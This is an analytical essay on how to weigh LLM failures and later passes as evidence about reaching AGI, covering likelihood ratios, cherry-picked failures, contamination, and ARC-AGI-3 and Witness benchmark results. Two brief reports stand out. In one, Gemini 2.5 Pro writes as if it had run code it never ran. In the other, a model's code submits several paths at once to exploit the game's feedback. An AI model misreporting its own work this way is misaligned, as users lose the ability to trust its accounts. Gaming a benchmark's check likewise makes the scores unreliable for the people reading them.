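| Both wrong | 0.5% | 10.5% |

Some of the gap between 77.5% and 56.8% comes from requiring right answers to both wordings, since someone who guesses would get one right half the time and both right a quarter of the time. But the figures also imply that when GPT-4.1 got the first wording right, it got the second right about 73% of the time, compared with about 69% overall. So a right answer was only weak evidence that the model had worked out that particular queue.

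An average can hide this. GPT-5-mini got exactly one of the two wordings right in a third of the pairs, but its scores over all sizes were 70% on one wording and 72% on the other, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

These models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, which is a serious obstacle with a thousand sentences to sort through. Jiang and Zhai therefore also tested GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning:

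| GPT-5.4's reasoning | Original wording, 4 to 1,024 people | Reworded, 4 to 1,024 | Original wording, 2,048 people | Reworded, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

Medium or high reasoning effort removed almost all the failures in problems with up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, the failures came back, mainly in the reworded problems. Length alone can't explain that, because at high effort the model still got 94% right in the original wording at the same length, and it never ran out of room to answer.

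However, the rewording was different at 2,048 people. In queues of up to 1,024, it affected the comparisons at one end, whereas at 2,048 it affected about half of the comparisons, scattered at random. Scattered changes are harder, since GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 74.9% with them on queues of up to 1,024, compared with the table's 82.6% for changes at one end. So the near-perfect scores come from the easier kind of rewording, and it isn't clear how far they would hold for the harder kind.

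The problem also has a shortcut. The two people in the question are always at the ends of the queue, so each appears in only one comparison. If Heather's only comparison puts her in front of Charles, she must be at the front, and the model can ignore everyone else. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the model can follow a thousand links. The model may also fail because it has trouble finding or reading a sentence in a long prompt, and Jiang and Zhai accept that the failures they report don't isolate a limit on multi-step reasoning.

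GPT-4.1's result is fairly weak evidence that LLMs need breakthroughs to reach AGI, since a system on course for AGI could easily fail when it has no chance to think. GPT-5.4's failures at 2,048 are better evidence, because the model still fails after a lot of reasoning. They would be stronger evidence if the model also failed with scattered rewordings at smaller sizes and couldn't solve the problem by running code.

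### Several failures with one cause

Sotala's essay describes about five kinds of failure. We can multiply their ratios together only if the failures are independent, which they aren't if they share a cause. Failures are independent if, once we know which side is right, one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

Suppose that a single weakness, such as relying on templates, has a 60% chance of existing if LLMs need breakthroughs and a 40% chance if they don't. A model with the weakness fails each test 90% of the time, and a model without it fails 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.) A single failure then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 if breakthroughs are needed, and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 if they aren't, a ratio of 1.29. More failures add surprisingly little:

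| Failures | Ratio if we multiply | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Five failures make it almost certain that the weakness exists. But the weakness is only 1.5 times as likely if breakthroughs are needed as if they aren't, so even a hundred failures can't raise the combined ratio above 1.5. Someone who started at 50% should end at 60%, whereas multiplying the ratios from the five failures would take them to 78%. To go higher than 60%, they would need evidence about the weakness, such as a demonstration that no amount of training removes it.

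Sotala suspects that the failures he describes have several causes. If so, they are closer to independent, and multiplying their likelihood ratios is more accurate, but they no longer support the single diagnosis that the models don't look at the actual problem.

Related models cause the same problem. The 25 models in GSM-Symbolic include different sizes of one model, minor updates, and pairs that differ only in their last stage of training. The critique in ICLR Blogposts kept one model per family, which left seven. Versions of one question are also related, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* based its error margins on the 100 underlying problems rather than the 1,000 questions it generated from them.

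### Failures that someone went looking for

A tester who tries 200 prompts and posts one failure tells us very little about how often the model fails. If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^200, or 98%. If the rate is 5%, the chance is above 99.99%. The likelihood ratio between the two rates is about 1.02, so finding a failure hardly helps us tell which rate is right.

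The number of failures would distinguish the two rates quite well. A 2% rate should produce about four failures in 200 prompts, and a 5% rate about ten. A report of ten failures would favour the higher rate by about 26 to 1, and a report of four would favour the lower one by about 11 to 1. So the most useful thing a tester can add to a striking example is how many prompts they tried.

On social media, nobody knows this number. If a million people each ask a model one question and it fails once in 10,000, there will be about 100 failures to share. Readers who see only the ten most striking will probably think the model is much worse than it is. Some formal tests also select for failure. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, for instance, kept only seed questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong.

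Hand-picked successes are no better as evidence than hand-picked failures. If a company tries its model on 200 open problems, it will almost certainly have a solution to announce whether the model solves 2% of such problems or 5%, so the announcement does little to show which rate is right. The same applies to a demonstration video that took 50 attempts.

Selection does much less harm when the claim is about whether something can happen at all. A correct proof of a famous theorem refutes the claim that LLMs can't do original mathematics, however many attempts failed first. Likewise, a single real failure refutes the claim that a model can do everything people can. But we need to know the total number of attempts to draw conclusions about what is typical.

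### Should outliers outweigh averages?

Ullman thinks that failures in outlying cases should outweigh a high average. He was answering a paper by Michal Kosinski, who had found that GPT-3.5 did as well as nine-year-olds on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. In one of them, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would believe it contained chocolate. Ullman then changed the story so that this was no longer the sensible answer:

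| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her that it's popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

He expected people to reply that a few failures shouldn't outweigh many successes, and answered with a comparison. Suppose a machine gets 100 products like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody should average these results and conclude that it has mastered more than 99% of multiplication, because it has probably memorised the small products.

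The comparison is convincing because a machine that had memorised the small products and one that could multiply would differ on 213 × 261, not because the failure is an outlier. Both machines would get the small products right, so those 100 successes have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and don't help us tell which machine we have. For the same reason, an outlying success can count for more than an average. If a machine failed 100 easy products but correctly answered 55,593 for 213 × 261, it would be hard to believe that it had guessed.

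So an odd failure deserves the extra weight Ullman's rule gives it only when the rival explanations predict different results for that case. For example, people who can multiply often get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, so a test without paper wouldn't distinguish them well from people who have only memorised their times tables.

Ullman also recommends starting out sceptical, because people readily see minds where there are none. That is a reason to begin with lower odds that a model has theory of mind, but using it again to discount each success would be a mistake.

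Later work supports part of his case. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and found that models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications fixes many of the errors on Ullman's stories. The failures were therefore real, but many were about how bags and boxes work rather than about beliefs. Ullman had allowed for this possibility in one of his stories about the cat. This explanation fits the last row of the table less well, since nobody needs to know anything about transparent plastic to see that Sam remembers what she put in the bag.

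His examples don't show how common such errors were, and he says he hasn't listed every case he tried. Small details could also change the model's answers. In an earlier version of the paper, he reported that the transparent bag had changed the answer to a second question as well, but that change turned out to depend on an extra space before one of the sentences.

A company that wants to know how often a model will misjudge what a customer knows needs an average rate, measured on ordinary conversations. For judging whether the current approach can reach AGI, trends matter more than a single average or a single outlier. The trend on theory-of-mind tests is mixed. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that GPT-3 mostly failed these tests and that GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard ones, but that small changes to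 a story still cause errors in the newer models.

Researchers would have to test each new generation of models on the same family of stories to find out whether those failures are becoming rarer. Ullman deliberately didn't provide a program to generate such stories, because he feared that developers would train models on its output and that passing the test would then no longer show whether a model had understood the stories.

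Jiang and Zhai found something like what he feared. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of other relations, such as who arrived earlier or who is more senior. It then scored 100% on those relations but barely improved on questions about who is in front of whom. Still, without a generator, researchers have only anecdotes and can't measure a failure rate or a trend, so keeping the generator private seems better than not having one.

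### Which failures are fundamental?

Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures into three types:

- **Fundamental failures** are usually intrinsic to the architecture of LLMs and affect many different tasks.
- **Application-specific limitations** appear in a particular field, such as moral judgment.
- **Robustness issues** are cases where a model does well until someone makes a minor change.

A fundamental failure would be the best possible evidence that LLMs need breakthroughs, because more development of the same architecture wouldn't fix it. But for the same reason, calling a failure fundamental comes close to assuming that LLMs need breakthroughs. The definition also combines two claims that need different evidence. Testing LLMs on many tasks can show that a failure is widespread, but to show that the architecture causes it, researchers would have to change the architecture, or at least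 change everything else and find that the failure remains.

The paper is a survey, so it mostly reports causes that other researchers have proposed. For example, it counts weak working memory as fundamental and cites work that blames the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words are used, for spreading its focus too thinly on complex tasks. Other work it cites blames next-word prediction as a training method, and some blames the lack of a body. These explanations could all be partly right, but only the first is about the architecture. A developer could change the training without changing the architecture.

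The same problem arises with cognitive biases, which Song and colleagues also call fundamental. They give three causes: biased text in the training data, feedback from biased human raters, and a design in which each word can draw only on the words before it. Only the third is architectural, and the survey cites evidence that it makes models sensitive to the order of information regardless of the training data. But people are sensitive to order too, so this failure would be weak evidence against AGI even if the architecture caused it.

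The types overlap, too. The survey lists theory of mind as an application-specific failure but attributes the remaining gaps partly to the architecture. It also describes most fundamental failures as robustness issues. The categories are useful for finding research on a failure, but they don't measure how hard it is to fix.

There is a rough test of this kind for the queue problem. Besides giving Qwen3.5-9B worked examples, Jiang and Zhai trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and consistency between wordings. The training didn't include the "in front of" relation, but the model's accuracy on that relation in the original wording rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, about the same as a model three times its size without this training. The architecture didn't change, so it can't have been what held the model at 55.6%. With 256 people or more, the trained model still often changed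 its answer when the wording changed. That could come from the architecture, the model's small size or the training, which used queues of no more than 128 people.

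## Decide what it would mean for a later model to pass

Sotala treats failures on his tests as strong evidence and later passes as no evidence. Whether this is reasonable depends on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that if one result of a test would lower your confidence in a claim, the opposite result must raise it.

Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates the rule with a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. According to Spee, the accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good one, because witches try to appear virtuous. They likewise took both fear in prison and a lack of fear as proof. Spee had met enough of the accused to hear both halves of each argument, while someone who followed a single trial would hear only one half, which might sound reasonable by itself.

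### Both results have to count

A claim can be true in a world where the model passes a test or in a world where it fails. Adding up the two cases gives the rule:

**P(claim) = P(claim if pass) × P(pass) + P(claim if fail) × P(fail)**

The left side is your confidence before the test, and the right side is your average confidence after it, weighted by how likely each result is. If the two sides differ, you have made a mistake, because you already expect your confidence to rise or fall on average and have no reason to wait for the test before adjusting it.

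Here is an example with invented numbers. You are 50% confident that the current approach generalises well enough to reach AGI without new breakthroughs. If it does, a model has a 10% chance of failing some simple but unfamiliar task. If it doesn't, the chance is 50%.

| Result | How likely it is | Confidence afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails | 30% | 17% | Down 33 points |
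| The model passes | 70% | 64% | Up 14 points |

The average is 0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × 64%, which is 50% again, apart from rounding.

The failure changes your confidence more than twice as much as a pass would have, which fits the rule because a pass was more than twice as likely. It also fits Sotala's surprise at the failures. If he expected the models to pass, a pass would have raised his confidence a little, and a failure lowers it a lot. But a pass must have been able to raise your confidence at least slightly, because if it would have left you at 50%, a failure has to leave you there too.

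### After the test is public

Repeating a puzzle word for word a year later is a different test, because by then the puzzle and its answer are on the internet and a lab may have trained its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Testers call this contamination. A contaminated model can pass whether or not it generalises well.

One way around this is to use fresh variants, new questions that need the same ability but that the model can't have trained on. Continuing from 17%, with more invented numbers:

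| Retest | Chance of a pass if the approach generalises | Chance if it doesn't | Confidence after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published task | 98% | 95% | 17% | 7% |
| Fresh variants | 90% | 40% | 31% | 3% |

We learn little if a later model passes the published task, which is close to what Sotala says. We would learn more if it also failed, because it would still be unable to do the task after the answer had become public.

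The same numbers apply to optimists. Someone who was sure the next model would solve the published puzzle can't treat its success as much of a vindication, because the sceptic expected it too.

We often don't know what a lab trained on. If there is an even chance that the model trained on the task, the probability of a pass is halfway between the two rows, at 94% if the approach generalises and 67.5% if it doesn't. A pass then raises the probability that the approach generalises from 17% to about 22%. So a pass is close to "zero evidence" only if we are nearly certain of contamination.

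### Is Sotala's position coherent?

It is, on two conditions. A success on the first, unseen test must have been able to raise his confidence in the current approach, since otherwise the failures weren't evidence. Some future test must also still be able to raise it, or he is no longer testing the claim.

Sotala's essay doesn't say what he would have concluded from an early success, but he does take some good news into account. He writes that in his experience newer models run into these failures less often, and that if larger models had kept improving, he might have expected the failures to disappear. He doubted this because GPT-4.5 had been disappointing. He calls this a crux, meaning a fact that would change his conclusion if it turned out otherwise. He would take more seriously the idea that scaling could lead to AGI if it again improved generalisation as fast as it used to.

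That satisfies the second condition, though improvement "at the rate it used to" is hard to measure. He makes a small mistake in applying his promise not to update even to models that nobody could have trained on the essay. Several such models passed the sliding puzzle almost at once.

### What happened to his tests

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day after Sotala posted his essay, so neither can have learned the puzzle from it. When readers tried both, o3 solved the puzzle by writing a breadth-first search, which checks every position one move away, then two moves away, and so on, so the first solution it finds is the shortest. o4-mini, on its high setting, answered 15 and gave a valid list of moves when the reader asked for one. When asked to prove that 15 was the minimum, it cited a breadth-first search and missed the much shorter proof from adding up the distances.

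Another reader got the right answer from o1, which was available before Sotala wrote the essay. Sotala had tried the puzzle on o3-mini but not on o1, so a slightly different choice of models would have given him a success to report along with the failures.

These successes are only weak evidence that the approach generalises. Sliding puzzles are a standard exercise for search programs, and the models had probably seen many solutions in training. Someone who thinks LLMs rely on templates would therefore also have expected a system that can run code to do fairly well. If a pass is 90% likely when the approach generalises and 70% likely when it doesn't, a pass raises the probability that it generalises from 17% to about 20%. Since the models are related and used the same method, three passes are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

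Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same method and explained it correctly, but never ran it. It then wrote as if it had, and answered 23 moves.

The later results in the comments are mixed:

- **Tic-tac-toe.** GPT-5 without thinking still lost to the usual fork. With thinking, it blocked the first fork, and when the player tried another instead of settling for a draw, GPT-5 won.
- **Counting sentences.** A user asked Claude Opus 4 whether a coach had kept to a maximum of ten sentences per message. It repeatedly reported that messages had fewer than ten sentences and therefore broke the limit.
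- **Chess.** o4-mini-high allowed checkmate within its first six moves and o3 after 16, whereas the older GPT-4o played 24 fairly good moves before it lost track of the pieces.

The sentence-counting mistake is the kind of new failure Sotala predicted. But a commenter is much more likely to write about a failure like that than about the messages Claude judged correctly. The chess results come from one game per model, and all these models are from 2025 or earlier.

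### Does it count if the model runs code?

The reader who tested o4-mini wasn't sure that its answer fully counted, since the model had probably written code to find it. Sotala replied that anything that gives the right result counts as a success.

That seems mostly right for his own claim. o3 chose a suitable algorithm without the hint that Claude 3.7 had needed. But its success is almost no evidence about the weak spatial reasoning that Sotala also suspected, because the program kept track of the pieces. To find out whether newer models still make pieces vanish, someone would have to give them the puzzle without letting them run code.

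Code can also hide that a model hasn't understood a problem. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzle games in which the player draws a path across a grid without knowing the rules for a valid path. If the player submits a wrong path, the game highlights the squares that break a rule. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.6 out of 100 when it had to type its own moves and 68.1 when it used Prime-Agent, an agent program that lets a model run code.

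Ning and colleagues then checked how Opus 5 had won. On some levels, the code had submitted three or more paths in one turn and used the game to find the right one. Without those levels, the score fell to 55.3. When they counted only the levels where Opus 5 had worked out the winning moves without code, it fell to 4.4. They warn that 4.4 doesn't measure what the model could do without code. In fact, it scored 30.6 when it typed its moves.

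The sliding puzzle's rules are given in the question, so a search program only keeps track of moves and positions. Witness tests whether a model can work out the rules, but a program that tries paths until one works can solve the puzzle without doing so. A tester who allows code should therefore read the code to see which part of the task it did.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to July

Sotala's tests are a few anecdotes, so it is hard to track results on them from one generation of models to the next. ARC-AGI-3 makes this easier. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes its unfamiliar environments as abstract and turn-based. They work like small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize keeps some games private for scoring and has published 25 others.

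The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for that level. So a model that scores 7.8% could have solved at least one game in ten, though Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, assumes it solved fewer. The ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

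When the test came out in late March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the findings. The models often identified what a single action did but couldn't combine these observations to work out how the game functioned. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it didn't work out that it had to line up the container before pouring.

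They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 labeled a game about key combinations as probably Breakout and looked for a paddle and a ball.

A sceptic could reasonably have counted this as strong evidence in May. The games were new to the models, people could solve them, the failure occurred across many games, and a year earlier Ruthenis had described a mechanism that fits it. But anyone who lowered their confidence in LLMs because of those scores was committed to raising it if the scores improved without an obvious trick.

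The scores soon improved. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July. That month, Alberto wrote that models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year if the trend continued. Two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's new model scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI thought its model's score of 7.8% was suspiciously low, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted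 the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises old material when space runs out. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and with GPT-5.6's earlier 7.8%. Neither comparison is fair, because the 38.3% is for the public games and the other two scores are from the official leaderboard. The fair comparison is with 13.3%, which makes the gain nearly threefold.

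OpenAI obviously wanted a higher score, but its excuse led to a testable prediction, and the prediction held. The ARC Prize also had a good reason for its policy of using a plain harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built by hand. It scored 97.1% on a game it knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the people who built the harness had done some of the thinking.

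François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, responded that he rejects any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that the developer offers to all customers, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. This seems like the right distinction, because letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no information about the game, and people who play the games don't lose their memory after every move.

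### September to December

The ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In its standard harness, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other setup, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. The figures below combine ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

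| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(The ARC Prize's list doesn't specify the setup for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the listed scores for the other three match their adapter results.)

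The setup changes both which model ranks first and how much extra thinking helps. Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium up, and the runs cost less. We would expect this if the model had been spending much of its effort in the standard harness re-deriving things it had already worked out.

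With either setup, the failure that looked serious in May has mostly disappeared. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. This is close to the ability that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 lacked.

There is a separate competition for programs that run offline. When the ARC Prize announced this year's results on 4 December, the best ARC-AGI-3 entry had scored 72.56%, and nobody had won the $700,000 grand prize. The organisation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

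### Did the labs train for the test?

Keeping the scoring games private prevents a lab from teaching its model the answers. Lukas Donkers, of the ARC-AGI-3 team, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that if those games leaked, labs could train on them. But the public games show what kind of puzzle to expect, and a lab can write thousands of similar ones.

Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump in its score, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training plausible. If such training explains most of the jump, Opus 5 should have improved much less on other kinds of unfamiliar puzzles.

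Guanghan Ning, the lead author of the Witness paper, had such puzzles. In an early version of his test, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that genre of puzzle, though his test couldn't show what Anthropic had done.

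Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower score overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less.

The paper that followed in September has enough data to check this. Ning and colleagues ran every model five times on each of 17 private games, which have 20 levels each. Their main score, calculated much like the ARC-AGI-3 score, covers only the first five levels, which introduce the rules.

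| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 divided by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard | 1.5% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Witness, first five levels | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
| Witness, first five levels, minimal harness | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Witness, all 20 levels | 1.8 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Witness, levels solved out of 1,700 | 203 | 405 | 2.0 |

The other rows weaken the case for targeted training, which looks very strong from the first two alone. The usual Witness harness displays the board as text and stores the model's hypotheses, which helped Opus 4.8 a lot. The minimal harness removes this help and is more like the one ARC-AGI-3 used, so the third row is a better comparison with the first. Opus 5 also solved twice as many levels as Opus 4.8, including later ones that the main score ignores. And a ratio looks large when the starting score is close to zero, as it was on ARC-AGI-3.

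Most likely, Opus 5 got better at working out unfamiliar rules in general, and better still at puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern. On the first five levels of Witness, it scored 27.6 against GPT-5.6 Sol's 23.0, a small gain for a model that had nearly finished ARC-AGI-3. But it completed all 20 levels in 10 of its 85 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

We can't tell from these scores how far the models are from people, because the human baseline comes from members of the Witness team, who hadn't seen the rules but are probably better at such games than most people.

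### Can training for a test produce a general skill?

Sotala assumes that if a lab trains a model on one of his tests, this will fix the model's result on that test and little else. Ning and colleagues tried something close to this by training Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 22 games and rewarding it for each level it solved. None of those games shared a rule with the private games.

Its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests of related skills, such as breaking ciphers and designing experiments. An even smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned nothing from the same training.

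Some of the skill therefore carried over to new rules and to different kinds of task, which counts against the strongest version of Sotala's assumption. But the trained model was still very bad at the games. Targeted training and general improvement are also less separate than the argument about Opus 5 implied, because a model can learn a general skill by practicing on enough varied puzzles. A tester can measure how far the skill extends by making the fresh variants less and less like the training material.

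In another of their experiments, on eight other Witness games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 when it had to discover the rules and 97.8 when the prompt stated them. General advice of the same length as the rules raised its score only to 63.6. Opus 5 could evidently apply the rules when given them, at least on the first five levels, so its trouble was mostly with discovering them. Discovering rules is much closer to what Sotala means by handling novelty than solving a sliding puzzle is, and future models can still pass or fail at it.

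### How to retest a failure

The steps below use the sliding puzzle as the example.

1. **Write down what each result would mean.** Estimate how likely a pass is if the current approach generalises and how likely it is if it doesn't. If the two numbers are nearly equal, a pass will tell you very little, so choose another test.
2. **Compare the dates.** Find out when the puzzle became public and when the model's training ended. A model from before April 2025 can't have learned from Sotala's essay, and a model from 2026 may have.
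3. **Repeat the original test, then use normal settings.** The first run shows whether the result has changed under the old conditions. The second shows what a user would get today. Report the harness, the cost and whether the model could run code.
4. **Make at least 20 fresh variants.** Change the names, the grid and the arrangement. Include puzzles in which a piece has to move out of another's way and back again, so that adding up the distances gives the wrong answer.
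5. **Check that people can solve them.** For an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains.
6. **Give the variants to the old model too.** If the old model passes them, they are easier than the original and can't show progress. If only the new model passes them, it has gained an ability that extends at least that far. If the new model passes the original but fails the variants, it has probably just learned the original.
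7. **Keep some variants private.** Marcus worries that labs train on the prompts he publishes, and a tester who publishes everything will have to start again with the next model. Witness avoids this with a program that generates new games and checks them, so its makers can replace the private set when it gets old.

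## Compare with what became of earlier failures

We can't yet test today's failures on next year's models, but we can check how later models did on similar failures in the past. The share they got right is a base rate, a starting estimate of how likely later models are to fix a new failure. We can then raise or lower that estimate based on the details of the case. The most complete record comes from an argument between Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander.

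### Fifteen prompts from 2020

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-2 continued text rather than answering questions, so he gave it openings to complete. When one opening described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus concluded that GPT-2's knowledge was superficial despite the data and computing power behind it, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

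That August, he and Ernest Davis published a new list of failures in MIT Technology Review, this time from GPT-3. In one example, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3's continuation has a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit.

Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, saw a cycle in this. Someone releases an impressive AI, and a critic finds trivial tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger AI of the same kind then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander tried some of the old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and marked the answers himself:

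| List | Prompts retried | Right on the newer GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's failures | 9 | 5 to 7, depending on strictness |
| GPT-3's failures | 6 | 4.5 |

Alexander also tried a similar prompt each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's exact words, and found no sign that it had. He blamed some of the remaining errors on the prompts. One prompt describes leaving keys in a pub and going home, and ends with "My keys are now". The model added "in my purse", which is a natural way to continue the sentence. When he asked the same thing as a question, the model correctly placed the keys in the pub.

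Alexander stressed that none of this proved Marcus wrong. Fixing the silliest mistakes of ELIZA, an early chatbot, wouldn't make it intelligent. But if GPTs lack some special human quality, he argued, Marcus's examples didn't reveal it, because the next model or two got them right.

### Marcus's reply

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he thought they still had the same underlying weakness, the lack of a model of how the world works. He and Davis had sorted the failures into six kinds: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of people and objects, and non sequiturs. He thought nobody could seriously claim that newer models had solved any of the six. He cared about whether people could still easily find failures of the same kind. A company could train its model on every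 published prompt, and the model could still fail on a new one.

That argument is reasonable, and close to Sotala's. Marcus was also open about how little evidence he had. OpenAI hadn't given him and Davis access to GPT-3, so they had tried about 150 prompts through someone else's account, which was enough for "a pretty good hunch", and they published all of the prompts.

Davis noticed that Alexander had retried only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't have seen any that had got worse. Suppose a model answers each of 150 questions correctly 60% of the time, at random, and gets 60 wrong. If we ask the same model those 60 again, it will get about 36 of them right, which looks like progress. It would also get about 36 of the other 90 wrong, but retesting only the failures wouldn't show this. When Davis reran the whole list from MIT Technology Review, he found fewer wild answers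 and some new successes, but also some new mistakes, and much less improvement overall than Alexander's six prompts had suggested.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined, because he expected that too.

Marcus and Alexander both thought it more likely than not that AI needs a paradigm shift. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected to Alexander's suggestion that he had claimed proof. He considered the failures evidence, and put the probability that a shift is needed at 90%, compared with the 60% he took from Alexander's forecasts. Those are odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 in favor, so new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 would have been enough to raise Alexander's probability to Marcus's.

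### GPT-4 gets all fifteen right

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a LessWrong user gave it the fifteen prompts from Alexander's essay and told it to complete each in 50 words or less. The user marked all fifteen answers correct.

Luck is a poor explanation. A model that was right half the time would get fifteen right in a row about once in 33,000 attempts, and one that was right 80% of the time would do it in only 3.5% of attempts.

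Contamination is a better explanation, since the prompts had been public for more than two years. One reader strongly suspected that OpenAI had included them in the training data on purpose. Another doubted that training on the old posts would help, because they contained the wrong answers, though Alexander's essay also contained the newer model's right answers. The best evidence against contamination is that someone reworded a couple of the prompts and GPT-4 did just as well.

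The retest also had the flaw Davis had pointed out, since all fifteen prompts were old failures. It is good evidence that GPT-4 could handle these prompts and probably close variants of them. It doesn't show how often GPT-4 failed on new questions of the same six kinds, which is what Marcus cared about.

### The bet on pictures

Alexander's essay began with pictures from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which in 2022 often drew everything in a prompt but combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to go away within months. A reader called Vitor thought they showed that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might be as hard as building AGI.

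They bet $100 on five prompts, including the fox, a cat in a top hat and a llama with a bell on its tail. A model would get ten tries at each. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, some model had drawn at least three of the five scenes correctly in every detail.

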